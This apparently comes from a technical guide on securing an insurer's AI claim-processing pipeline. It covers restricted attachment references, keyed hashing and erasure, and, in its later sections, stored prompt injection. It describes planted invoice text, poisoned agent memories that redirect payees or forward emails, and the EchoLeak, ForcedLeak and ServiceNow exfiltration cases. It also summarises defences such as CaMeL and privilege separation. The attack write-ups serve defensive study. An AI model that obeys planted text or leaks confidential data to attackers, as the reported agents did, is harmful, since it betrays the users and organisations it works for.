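Human answers also contain errors, so they are an imperfect standard. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data for a medical review, and says a second person reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. People and models also struggle with the same material. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, human reviewers had disagreed with each other on 61% of the items the AI got wrong.

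People working with models can do better than people alone. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that model extraction checked by people was faster and more accurate than fully manual review of patient records. Gartlehner and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy, from 89.0% to 91.0%, and a median saving of 41 minutes per study.

A sensible arrangement for the insurer is to have a second model check every record and send disagreements to a clerk. The second model should read the page image with its own prompt, because a model given the same extracted text will repeat the parser's mistakes. Clerks should also check a random sample of the records on which the models agree, including fields marked "absent", without seeing the stored values.

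When a clerk's answer differs from the database, another clerk should decide which is right and record why. Sometimes the two differ because a definition is unclear. In the study of medical journals, reviewers corrected about a third of the audited "data sharing" labels, mostly because they had disagreed about what counted as sharing. If two clerks disagree about what counts as emergency treatment, the insurer has to rewrite the field's description before it can count the errors.

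## Keeping sensitive attachments behind restricted references

An auditor of claim 1042 has to open its original documents, including the psychiatric report. The insurer needs the report only to confirm that a doctor prescribed the treatment. Most of the clerks and programs that handle the claim don't need access to it.

If the intake program copied the report's text into the claim record, anyone who can query claims could read it, and every export and backup would contain another copy. The provenance log would be a worse place for the text because the log is append-only, and deleting an entry would look like tampering. Text in a prompt goes to the model's supplier, which may store requests for a time. The model can also repeat a diagnosis in the notes field or in a summary that many more people read.

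The record should hold a restricted reference instead of the sensitive attachment. The reference is an identifier that reveals nothing on its own and leads to the file only after an access check.

### Opening the report through a reference

Suppose clerk 17 has to check the prescription.

1. **Identifier.** At intake, a program stored the report under a random name such as "att_9f2c61d0..." and put only that name in the record. The name doesn't derive from the patient, the claim number or the file's digest.
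2. **Request.** The clerk asks to open the attachment and picks a purpose from a fixed list, here "check prescription". A free-text reason would soon put diagnoses in the log.
3. **Access check.** Ordinary code checks whether clerk 17 works on this claim today and whether the purpose justifies opening this file. If the clerk changes departments in June, the same reference stops working for that clerk in June.
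4. **Delivery.** The program shows the page in a viewer for a short time and doesn't hand over a permanent copy.
5. **Log entry.** The program records the request, including a refused one.

```json
{
  "event": "a9", "type": "attachment access", "status": "allowed",
  "time": "2026-04-08T10:31:07Z",
  "reference": "att_9f2c61d0...", "pages": [1],
  "requested_by": "clerk 17", "purpose": "check prescription",
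  "policy": "attachments 4", "viewer_seconds": 60
}
```

A curious clerk can give a false purpose for opening a report. But if someone opens 40 reports, gives "check prescription" as the purpose each time, and records a result for only three, a supervisor has a reason to ask about the other 37.

A language model should not make the access decision. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves or refuses AI agents' actions. In a test of 15 models, each faced up to eight scenarios in which someone without authority tried to get it to use a dangerous tool. The fully tested models refused in 38% to 100% of the scenarios. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded, because its policy denies those tools to unauthorized callers regardless of the model.

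The gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The insurer's file store should therefore accept requests only from the access service.

### Links that work for anyone who has them

A simpler design stores a long, secret web address for each attachment. Anyone with the link can open the file without an account. But browsers and servers don't treat addresses as secrets. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* lists the ways such links leak: browser history, server logs, email backups, scripts from other companies on the same page, and browsers that send visited addresses to a central server to check for phishing.

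Security tools can also leak private links, because email systems often forward links automatically to scanning services, and some of these publish what they scan. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) searched 6.1 million web addresses from scanners, web archives and text-sharing sites and found 12,331 potential exposures, including 12 open sessions for signing documents such as job offers. In hand-checked samples of 12 to 34 links per category, at most 15% were false alarms, so most of the findings are probably real, though not all are serious.

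Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *The Tragedy of Convenience*, studied links sent by text message, using websites that publicly display messages sent to disposable phone numbers. They confirmed 701 links, from 177 services, that exposed personal data. At 172 of the services, possession of the link was enough. All 701 still worked more than a year after delivery, and 46% of them were at least two years old. (The paper also describes this as 46% of links remaining active after two years, but the sample contains only links that still worked, so it can't show how many expire.)

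Many of the links were also easy to guess. Danish and colleagues estimated the randomness of each token, the secret part of the link, in bits:

H = L × log₂|A|

L is the number of characters in the token and |A| is the number of possible characters. Eight characters chosen from 26 letters and ten digits give about 41 bits. Of the 172 services, 125 used tokens with fewer than 64 bits, and at 13 of these the researchers reached another customer's data within ten guesses. One transport company numbered its quotes in order, so changing 123456-AB to 123457-AB opened the next customer's quote. The formula assumes the characters are random, so it overstates how hard a token like that is to guess.

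Tennison recommends at least 120 bits of randomness, which a standard random identifier (a version 4 UUID) provides. A restricted reference could use fewer, because guessing it isn't enough to open the file. The insurer should still use at least 120 bits in case a programmer forgets the access check on a page.

### Signed links that expire

Cloud storage services offer links that expire. The service checks a signature that covers the file, the permitted action and the expiry time, so nobody can extend the link by editing it. *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, in Amazon's S3 storage guide, describes these links as "bearer tokens". Anyone who has a link can use it repeatedly until it expires, which can take up to seven days.

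| | Secret link | Signed link that expires | Restricted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the file | Anyone with the link | Anyone with the link, until it expires | Whoever passes the check at that moment |
| What a copy in a log exposes | The file | The file, until the link expires | That an attachment exists |
| How to withdraw access | Replace the link for everyone | Disable the signer's credential or permission | Change one person's rights |
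| Whom the access log identifies | Often nobody | The account that signed the link | The person who opened the file |

When somebody uses the link, S3 checks the signer's permissions, not the reader's. If a clerk forwards the link to a journalist, the check still succeeds. S3 checks the expiry time only when a download begins, so a large download can finish after the link expires.

Signed links leak through logs as well. Programs and company proxies routinely record full web addresses, and AWS's *Logging interactions and mitigations* recommends removing the signatures before saving the addresses, as S3 does in its own access logs. In *Pre-signed at your Service*, De Jager (2023) tested what an intruder could do with a signed link made on a compromised machine. The link kept working for just over six hours, even after the machine had shut down. The logs that would show its use are off by default.

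An expiring link is still a reasonable way to deliver a file after an access check succeeds. AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs* describes a lifetime of 60 seconds as practical under the right conditions, and S3 can refuse requests from outside the insurer's network. The program should create the link when the clerk clicks "open" and never save it in the record. Companies use such links mainly to avoid passing large files through their own servers. A few psychiatric reports a day cause little load, so the insurer could send the pages through its access service without using links.

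### What a model should receive

The model that prepares payments needs to know whether there is a valid prescription. It can receive this:

```json
{
  "attachment": "att_9f2c61d0...",
  "file_type": "PDF",
  "fields": {
    "prescription_present": "yes",
    "signed_by_doctor": "yes",
    "matches_invoice": "yes"
  }
}
```

The reference serves as a handle. The model can ask the access service to send the attachment to a medical reviewer without reading a word of it. aiAuthZ treats passwords in a similar way: an agent refers to a password by name, and the gateway inserts it only after approving the action. (Handles also help against prompt injection, since a model can't follow a sentence that it never receives.)

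The three answers are typed fields, each limited here to a choice from a fixed list. Either a clerk or a model fills them in. The model runs on the insurer's own machines and has no access to anything else. Somebody responsible for data protection should approve the list of fields, because a typed field can disclose as much as a paragraph. For example, "Department: psychiatry" would reveal what the restricted reference is meant to hide, and so would the original file name. Every attachment should get a restricted reference, including harmless ones, because if only sensitive files had one, having a reference would reveal that a file is sensitive.

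Sometimes yes and no are not enough. If the patient disputes whether the treatment was an emergency, a reviewer may need the doctor's wording, and a redacted copy can supply it. The copy is a new file with its own reference, digest and history:

```json
{
  "event": "d2", "type": "redaction",
  "input": "att_9f2c61d0...", "output": "att_41be07aa...",
  "software": "redactor 1.6", "checked_by": "clerk 22",
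  "removed": [
    {"page": 1, "box": [0.10, 0.08, 0.52, 0.14], "reason": "identity"},
    {"page": 2, "box": [0.10, 0.30, 0.90, 0.71], "reason": "not needed"}
  ]
}
```

The event records where the redactor removed words and why, but not the words themselves. A field extracted from the redacted copy links to that copy, and an authorised auditor can follow the event back to the original. If redactor 1.6 turns out to miss names in page headers, the insurer can find every copy that version made.

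A black rectangle drawn over a name in a PDF usually leaves the name in the file, where a parser will extract it. The redaction program should build the redacted copy from page images with the sensitive areas painted over, then run OCR on those images to produce new text. Comparing the parser's text with the visible page, as the insurer already does for invoices, would reveal any name left under a rectangle.

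Fully automatic redaction is risky because a missed name exposes the patient, whereas a false alarm only makes the redacted copy harder to read. Danish and colleagues used a locally run model to look for personal data in the text of 87,080 web pages. It flagged 1,916, and reviewers confirmed 553 of them. Many of the others contained real names or addresses that belonged to companies or staff. Reviewers who check only flagged pages learn little about what a model missed. Even if every name is redacted, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can identify someone, so the copy needs an access check too.

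### How a digest can give away its content

Nobody can compute the psychiatric report from its SHA-256 digest, but an attacker can sometimes guess the input and check the guess. A nine-digit insurance number has a billion possible values. In 2012, the chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that a laptop could hash every US Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024, FTC staff put the time at "a matter of seconds". A high-end graphics card now computes about 27 billion SHA-256 digests a second, so it can hash a billion numbers in about 0.04 seconds. An attacker can also compute the digests once and store them with their numbers. At 32 bytes per digest and four per number, the complete list fits in 36 GB.

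A whole report has far more possible contents, unless most of it is predictable. Suppose a clinic uses a standard letter and the attacker knows the patient's name. With 200 possible diagnoses and 365 possible dates, there are 73,000 versions of the extracted text to try. The PDF itself is harder to guess because it usually contains details such as its creation time. The more an attacker knows about the hashed values, the easier they are to identify, according to guidance from Spain's data-protection authority summarised in Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*.

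Even if nobody can guess a file's contents from its digest, matching digests can still reveal who holds the file. The same file always has the same digest, so anyone with a copy of the report can confirm that the insurer holds it too. The FTC alleged in a complaint that the online counselling service BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses of its visitors and users. According to the complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would recover the addresses, and Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

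The content addressing that works well for invoices is therefore a poor choice for this attachment. The insurer should store it under the random identifier and use a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation. The standard method is HMAC:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) || H((k ⊕ b) || m))

Here m is the file, k is the key padded to a fixed length, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and a and b are published constants. An attacker without the key can't check whether a guessed insurance number is right, and a random 256-bit key has too many possible values to try them all. If the key leaks, the attacker can again find the number by trying all billion possibilities.

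The insurer could use one key for all files, which would let it recognise duplicates, or a separate key for each file. Separate keys are better for medical attachments because the insurer can destroy the key for one patient's file without affecting anyone else's records. To prove to an auditor that a report hasn't changed, the insurer hands over the report and only that report's key.

### Erasing the report and keeping its history

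Suppose the patient later asks the insurer to erase the report. Deleting it from the live store is easy, but copies remain in backups, some of which nobody can edit. The log also has to keep showing who opened the attachment. Encryption can reconcile these demands if the insurer prepares for it at intake:

1. Generate a random key for the report and encrypt the file with it.
2. Encrypt everything made from the report with the same key, including page images, extracted text, redacted copies and the key for its HMAC.
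3. Keep the file's key in a separate key store, itself encrypted with a master key.
4. On erasure, delete the file's key from the key store and from the key store's backups.
5. Add an event recording the erasure, and leave the earlier events in place.

The encrypted report may survive on a backup tape for years, but nobody can read it. The log's hash chain still verifies because it covers the events and not the file. An auditor can see that clerk 17 opened att_9f2c61d0 on 8 April and that the insurer later erased it.

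The weak point is usually the key store. If its backups last 30 days, the report can still be decrypted for 30 days after the insurer destroys the key. Destroying the key also doesn't delete copies that somebody has already decrypted, such as a clerk's download or a prompt saved by a model supplier. The insurer has to find and delete those separately, which is another reason to make few of them.

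### How aiAuthZ handles redaction

aiAuthZ solves part of this problem with less machinery. Its audit log is a hash chain, and each row's hash covers the decision and digests of the content. The content itself, such as a user's message, sits encrypted in other columns that the hash doesn't cover. When the retention period ends, a program empties those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds an event about the redaction. Nothing that the hash covers has changed, so the whole chain still verifies.

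Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the program deletes the encrypted text and keeps the key. A single master key encrypts all the sensitive columns, so an old database backup stays readable as long as that key exists. Destroying the key would erase everybody's data, so an insurer would need to add a separate key for each file.

Some information also survives in the log's rows. The paper describes the message digests as plain SHA-256, so anyone with the log could still guess a short message after its erasure. The log also records the reason for each refusal, and one of the paper's examples includes the path of the file the agent requested. If an insurer kept reports in folders named after patients, a refused request would leave a patient's name in a row that the system never deletes. Random identifiers and fixed reason codes avoid this.

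### What data-protection law accepts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection, so the insurer needs both an ordinary legal basis for using the report and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). The insurer must erase the report once it no longer needs it and any legal retention period has ended. A patient's request for erasure doesn't always take effect at once, because Article 17 lets a company keep data it needs for a legal claim, which could include a dispute over the rejected payment.

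The closest official guidance on permanent logs is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's national data-protection authorities. The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final text on 7 July 2026. The guidelines partly exclude ledgers that one organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB notes that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data. The measures also suit the insurer's log, because it too is designed to be hard to edit.

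| What the ledger contains | EDPB's position |
|---|---|
| Readable personal data | Strongly discouraged |
| Encrypted data | Still personal data; unreadable after the key's destruction, unless the key leaked or someone breaks the algorithm |
| Plain hash | In general, not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| Keyed hash, or hash with a long secret random value | Still personal data; should not be linkable to the original once the secret is gone |
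| Perfectly hiding commitment | Useless once the data and the secret value are gone |

A commitment is a number that fixes a file's content without revealing it. A common scheme computes C = g^m h^r, where m represents the file, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public. For every possible file there is some r that gives the same C, so nobody can tell from C which file it was, even with unlimited computing power. However, someone who breaks the underlying mathematics could claim that C stood for a different file. Many implementations use elliptic curves, whose security some cryptographers now doubt. HMAC with a separate key for each file is the simpler choice for claim 1042.

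The EDPB's advice on keyed hashes is not entirely consistent. It recommends a pointer, commitment or keyed hash in one paragraph where personal data must go on a blockchain, but in another it advises against recording personal data there in readable, encrypted or hashed form. The most likely reading is that the insurer should keep even keyed hashes out of a permanent ledger unless it needs them there. An insurer that anchors only one root a night, covering thousands of events, has little reason to put a digest of the report anywhere public.

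The EDPB accepts that an entry may remain after erasure, so that the other entries can still be verified, if nobody can reasonably link it to a person. The event is personal data as long as the log connects att_9f2c61d0 to claim 1042 and another table connects the claim to the patient. Once the insurer has to cut that connection, the event proves only that some clerk opened some attachment.

Engineers would like a rule that destroying the encryption key counts as erasure. During the consultation, some respondents asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB (2026) refused and listed the request among misinterpretations of its draft. Companies therefore can't be certain in advance that a method complies, but the refusal is sound because the result depends on how well each company controls its keys. Destroying a key doesn't erase the file if a forgotten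 copy of the key store still exists.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the same data is personal for everyone who holds it. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Hashing, Pseudonymization, and the Evolving Boundaries of Personal Data Protection* reports a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that this can depend on the organisation holding the data. An outside auditor who has a keyed hash but not the key might therefore not hold personal data, although the EDPB's guidelines classify such hashes as personal data without distinguishing between holders. The ruling changes little for the insurer, which has both the key and the claims table.

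In the United States, FTC staff regard data as anonymous only if nobody can ever connect them to a person again. The law firm Ogletree calls this "a potentially impossible result". The EDPB considers the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, which a company can at least assess. An insurer that has destroyed a key should still delete the encrypted file from every system it can edit, and rely on the missing key only for backups it can't edit.

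## How stored text can later be followed as an instruction

A restricted reference keeps the psychiatric report in claim 1042 out of a model's input. The notes field has no such barrier, because the insurer stores notes for people and programs to read later. If the white line from page 2 gets into that field, it doesn't harm the database, but a language model that reads the field could follow the line as an instruction.

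### Commands and data

A program might save a note with this SQL command:

```sql
INSERT INTO note (claim, content) VALUES (1042, ?);
```

In a parameterised query, a placeholder such as a question mark shows where a value belongs. The database parses the command before it inserts the value, so nothing in the text can change the command. If a program pastes the text into the command instead, even the surname O'Brien causes trouble, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the value and tries to parse the remaining letters as SQL. An attacker can use the same weakness to run commands, which is called SQL injection.

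A language model has no equivalent of the question mark. A program that wants a summary joins its instructions and the notes into one text and converts it into tokens. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(t_(n+1) | t_1, t_2, ..., t_n)

A model processes its instructions and the text of a document in the same calculation. For example, the first 200 tokens may be the insurer's instructions and the next 60 a sentence from a clinic's invoice. Developers put special markers around instructions and train models to give those instructions priority, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

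In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a fix like the parameterised query. He thinks prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in that way. He prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using special rights they don't have themselves. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

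This argument is based on how current models work and doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. Current models also tell the two apart much of the time. In Howard's quiz test, neither assistant visibly obeyed the commands in the text layer. But a model that usually ignores planted commands is much weaker protection than a parameterised query. If a model ignored 99.9% of planted sentences, somebody who put one in each of 1,000 invoices would still have a 63% chance of at least one being obeyed (1 − 0.999^1000), assuming the attempts were independent.

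### The white line, seven months later

Suppose the insurer had never compared page 2 with its image, and the model had copied the white line into the notes field in April. No later check would flag the copied line, because the evidence link would match the file exactly and the row would have a valid digest.

In November, a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the year's disputed claims. The assistant's program fetches the notes for each claim and puts them into a prompt, where the white line looks the same as a clerk's entry. The assistant might then report that the insurer approved claim 1042 in April and later rejected it, although nobody had approved it. If the program saves the summary, it creates a second copy of the false approval, with the insurer's own assistant as its author and no link to the invoice.

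Whoever hid the line in the invoice doesn't need access to the assistant or need to know that it exists. The insurer might not have bought the assistant yet when the invoice arrived.

### Four stages

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide this kind of attack into four stages. They call it cross-session stored prompt injection, because the text enters in one session and takes effect in another:

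| Stage | What happens | In claim 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the system | The invoice arrives |
| Persistence | The text, or something derived from it, outlasts the session | The code saves it in the notes field |
| Incorporation | A later session puts it into a model's input | The assistant's program fetches the notes |
| Activation | It changes what the model writes or does | The summary reports an approval |

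A stored summary or paraphrase can have the same influence as the original wording, so an insurer that searches its database for the exact sentence may miss some of the copies.

To measure the stages separately, Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance. They ran the cases on five models in an agent system with a memory, a file store and 14 tools. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save data. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept only the stored data, and started a new session with an innocent request from a user.

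| Step | Average success for the attacker | Most common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the store | 77.4% | The agent explicitly refused |
| Re-entering a later context | 86.3% | The agent didn't search the store |
| Activation | 64.6% | The agent kept to its existing criteria |
| All steps | 41.9% | |

Each of the first three rates covers only the cases that got through the step before. For a single model, the overall rate is the product of the three. (The averages multiply to 43.2% instead of 41.9% because the researchers averaged each column over models and domains separately.)

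Models with similar overall rates can differ in how often they save planted text and how often they act on it later. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved 37.0% of the planted texts and acted on every one that was later retrieved. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those retrieved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably among the strongest of the five models, had the highest overall rate in all three domains, so more capable models were not necessarily safer in these tests.

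The attacker's aim mattered even more than the choice of model. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, attempts to change the agent's actions in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in 6.8%. A plausible explanation, from Xie and colleagues, is that a model can accept a false fact without giving up anything it has been told to do, while a new preference has to replace the criteria it already uses. The white line in claim 1042 is a planted false fact, because it makes a false statement and contains no request. In the finance cases, which are closest to an insurer's work, attempts to plant false facts succeeded 58.5% of the time.

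### Where the insurer can break the chain

Because the rates multiply, reducing any one to zero stops the attack. The insurer has the most control over incorporation, since ordinary code decides which fields go into a prompt. If the program never fetches the notes, the white line can't affect the summary. Activation depends on the model, so the insurer can make it less likely but can't rule it out.

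Agents retrieved the stored text in every case when they loaded the store automatically, and in about half of cases when they had to search it. An assistant whose program fetches the notes for every claim is like the first kind, so the 86.3% average understates the risk for it.

The tests differ most from the insurer's system at the writing step. The tested agents decided what to save, and refusing to save was their main protection at that step. In a fixed extraction pipeline, the model returns fields and code saves them, so no agent decides whether to keep the text. If every write succeeded and the later rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 0.863 × 0.646, or about 56%. This is a rough estimate, because a later model might also ignore the texts that the agents refused to save.

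A fixed pipeline also has the advantage of saving only what fits the schema. A date field, for example, can't hold a sentence. The notes field in claim 1042 is an exception because it accepts any wording. Even then, the pipeline would attach a planted sentence to only one claim, whereas an agent with a general-purpose memory can save it as a rule for all its future work.

Screening the text doesn't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues tried four open-source detectors, and the best found 14.8% of the attacks in the first session and 36.2% in the second. The other three found at most 3.7% and 15.3%.

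### Finished work with the wrong answer

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 288 cases to test whether anyone would notice an attack when it took effect. In one, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. The researchers then remove the note and start a new session. When a user asks for an ordinary expense summary, the agent names Harbor Clearing instead.

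The attack came from outside content in 192 of the cases. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on two agent systems, each with two models. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Agent system and model | Rule saved | Followed, once saved | Saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
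| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

In an average of 55.7% of the runs with a saved rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as repeating itself. An insurer that monitors its assistant only for crashes, unfinished summaries and strange sequences of actions would miss these cases. To catch them, somebody would have to compare the name in the summary with the name in the expense record.

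The share of saved rules is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and an agent that didn't save the rule got a second request. GPT-5 judged the results even though it was one of the models tested. The third column is more informative for an insurer whose code has already saved the text, but both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

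In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude Code work through four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test. The share of initially saved rules that it followed fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini. Agents can revise or lose their memories as they work, but a database row stays the same until someone changes it, so the insurer shouldn't expect the white line to disappear from claim 1042 over time.

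A planted instruction worked nearly as well in an image as in text. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the choice the attacker wanted in 40.0% of later sessions when the instruction was part of an image on a web page, compared with 42.5% when it was text and 2.5% when the image was clean.

### A safe result from an empty store

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested whether agents would find a hostile document in a collection, save its rule about forwarding emails, and follow that rule in a later session. In the first 210 runs, across 21 models, the collection was empty, so the agents had no hostile document to find, and none sent confidential material to an attacker. After Leong added the document, three Gemini models that had looked resistant leaked data: one in one of ten runs, another in five, and the third in all ten.

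A second fault made models look safer than they were. The test program's memory tool saved each entry's name but not its content, so the agents could not recall the attacker's rule. With the tool repaired, GPT-5.1 leaked data in all ten runs. When Leong put the bug back on the same day, the model leaked data in none. In October 2026, Leong repeated the test on 29 models and model versions and withdrew the earlier conclusion that leading models save such rules but rarely act on them. Seven of the 29 leaked data in at least nine out of ten runs, 11 did so less often, and 11 never did.

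Some of the remaining zeros also had an innocent explanation. The last session asked only for a draft, and several models sent no email at all. Leong then supplied some project news and asked three of those models to draft and send the message:

| Model | Leaked when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

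Leong wrote the new request after seeing the first results and changed two things at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The comparison does show that the zeros were not evidence of resistance. An insurer testing its own assistant should plant a harmless test sentence in a copy of the claims database, confirm that the sentence reaches the model, and give the model a task in which obeying the sentence would be visible.

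The text a model had saved was a good predictor of its later behavior. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding rule in memory ended in a leak. None of the other 23 runs did; in those, the memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the attacker's address. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests a drawback of verbatim extraction. The insurer's code copies a sentence exactly, as an auditor would want, so it never adds a warning like those some of these agents wrote for themselves.

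In another of Leong's experiments, GPT-5.1 still leaked data in 74 of 99 runs after the tool for recalling memories was removed from the last session. Each leak followed a new search of the document collection. When the search tool was removed as well, the model leaked data in none of 285 runs. These runs predate the repair of the memory tool, so the exact rates are uncertain. The insurer would likewise achieve little by deleting the white line from the notes field if the assistant could still search the extracted text of the invoice.

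These tests used simulated tools, a collection of only three documents, and ten runs for most models, so the results are too coarse to rank the models. They also don't support waiting for the next version to fix the problem, since GPT-5 leaked in one of ten runs and its successor, GPT-5.1, leaked in all ten.

### EchoLeak and two business databases

Researchers have also found the problem in commercial products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) reports that an email from any outside sender could make Copilot leak whatever was in its context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

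Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the email stayed in the mailbox and did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email along with internal documents. Copilot then put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to an outside server as soon as the answer appeared. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

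The email got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter because it read like a request to its human recipient. Copilot's answer also didn't mention the email, so an employee checking the sources Copilot listed would not have found the cause. This is another reason for the insurer's log to list everything a program sends to a model.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the flaw in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is evidence that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that criminals were using it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

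EchoLeak resembles the insurer's pipeline more closely than the agent tests do, because the mail server stored the message without a model selecting it. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's AI agent platform Agentforce, is an even closer match. Companies use a web form to collect enquiries from possible customers, and the software saves the answers as customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that instructions entered in such a form could have let an attacker steal other customer data through an AI agent. Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). It had a severity score of 9.4, and Salesforce has since patched it.

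AppOmni, which sells monitoring for AI agents, found a clear case of a confused deputy in ServiceNow, a system for handling support tickets. One of its researchers set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator later asked an AI agent to process the ticket, agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the first one, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation.

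The agents in that test ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. If the assistant in claim 1042 works the same way, a sentence written by someone who can only submit invoices would reach a model that has the same access as the manager who asked for the summary.

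## Passing on typed fields instead of text

The insurer can keep the clinic's text away from a model with a manager's access by dividing the assistant's work between two models. A quarantined model reads the invoice but cannot act, while a privileged model can look up records and prepare payments but never sees the invoice. Security engineers call this privilege separation. Niels Provos and colleagues proposed it for operating systems in 2003 to limit the damage a hostile user could do.

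The protection depends on what the quarantined model can pass to the privileged model. If it can pass a paragraph, that paragraph may contain the planted sentence, and the split gives no protection.

### Opaque variables

The strictest answer is to pass on only a name for the text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, added a controller to the two models. The controller is ordinary code that stores untrusted text in variables, and the privileged model sees only the variables' names. If a manager asks for a summary of the clinic's email, the steps are:

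1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the manager.

The quarantined model may still follow a command in the email, but it has no tools, so the worst it can do is write a misleading summary. Jacob and Hu, whose designs come later, call such variables opaque because the privileged model can move them around but can't read their contents.

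Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single mistake that lets text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use a summary to persuade the manager to do something unwise, such as pasting private data into a website.

The insurer should also start a new quarantined call for each document, so that one clinic's invoice can't change another patient's record. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar separation in an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still get itself included, as a real invoice could, but it can't affect how the agent treats other files.

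### CaMeL's tags

Opaque variables don't protect the values inside them. If a hidden sentence makes the quarantined model return a criminal's bank account number, the privileged model will put that variable into a payment command without detecting the problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw, using a swapped email address as their example, and designed a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025) explains how the system works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

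The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads a document. For claim 1042, the program might be:

```python
invoice = get_document("o2")
account = ask_quarantined("Find the bank account", invoice)
total   = ask_quarantined("Find the total", invoice)
pay(account, total)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Because "account" comes from the invoice, its tag marks it as untrusted. A policy can then allow the payment only if the insurer has already confirmed that account, and otherwise refer it to a person. The insurer's evidence links and provenance log already hold much of the information needed for these tags.

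CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. Reading a document is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be a small one that runs on the insurer's own machines. The supplier of the privileged model then never receives the psychiatric report.

But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who must approve too many actions start approving all of them. A plan that the model writes before anyone reads the document also works poorly for tasks where the next step depends on its contents.

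### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the privileged model use some of a document's content. The quarantined model may pass on four types of value:

- integers
- decimals
- yes/no answers
- a choice from a fixed list, which the developer has checked for safety

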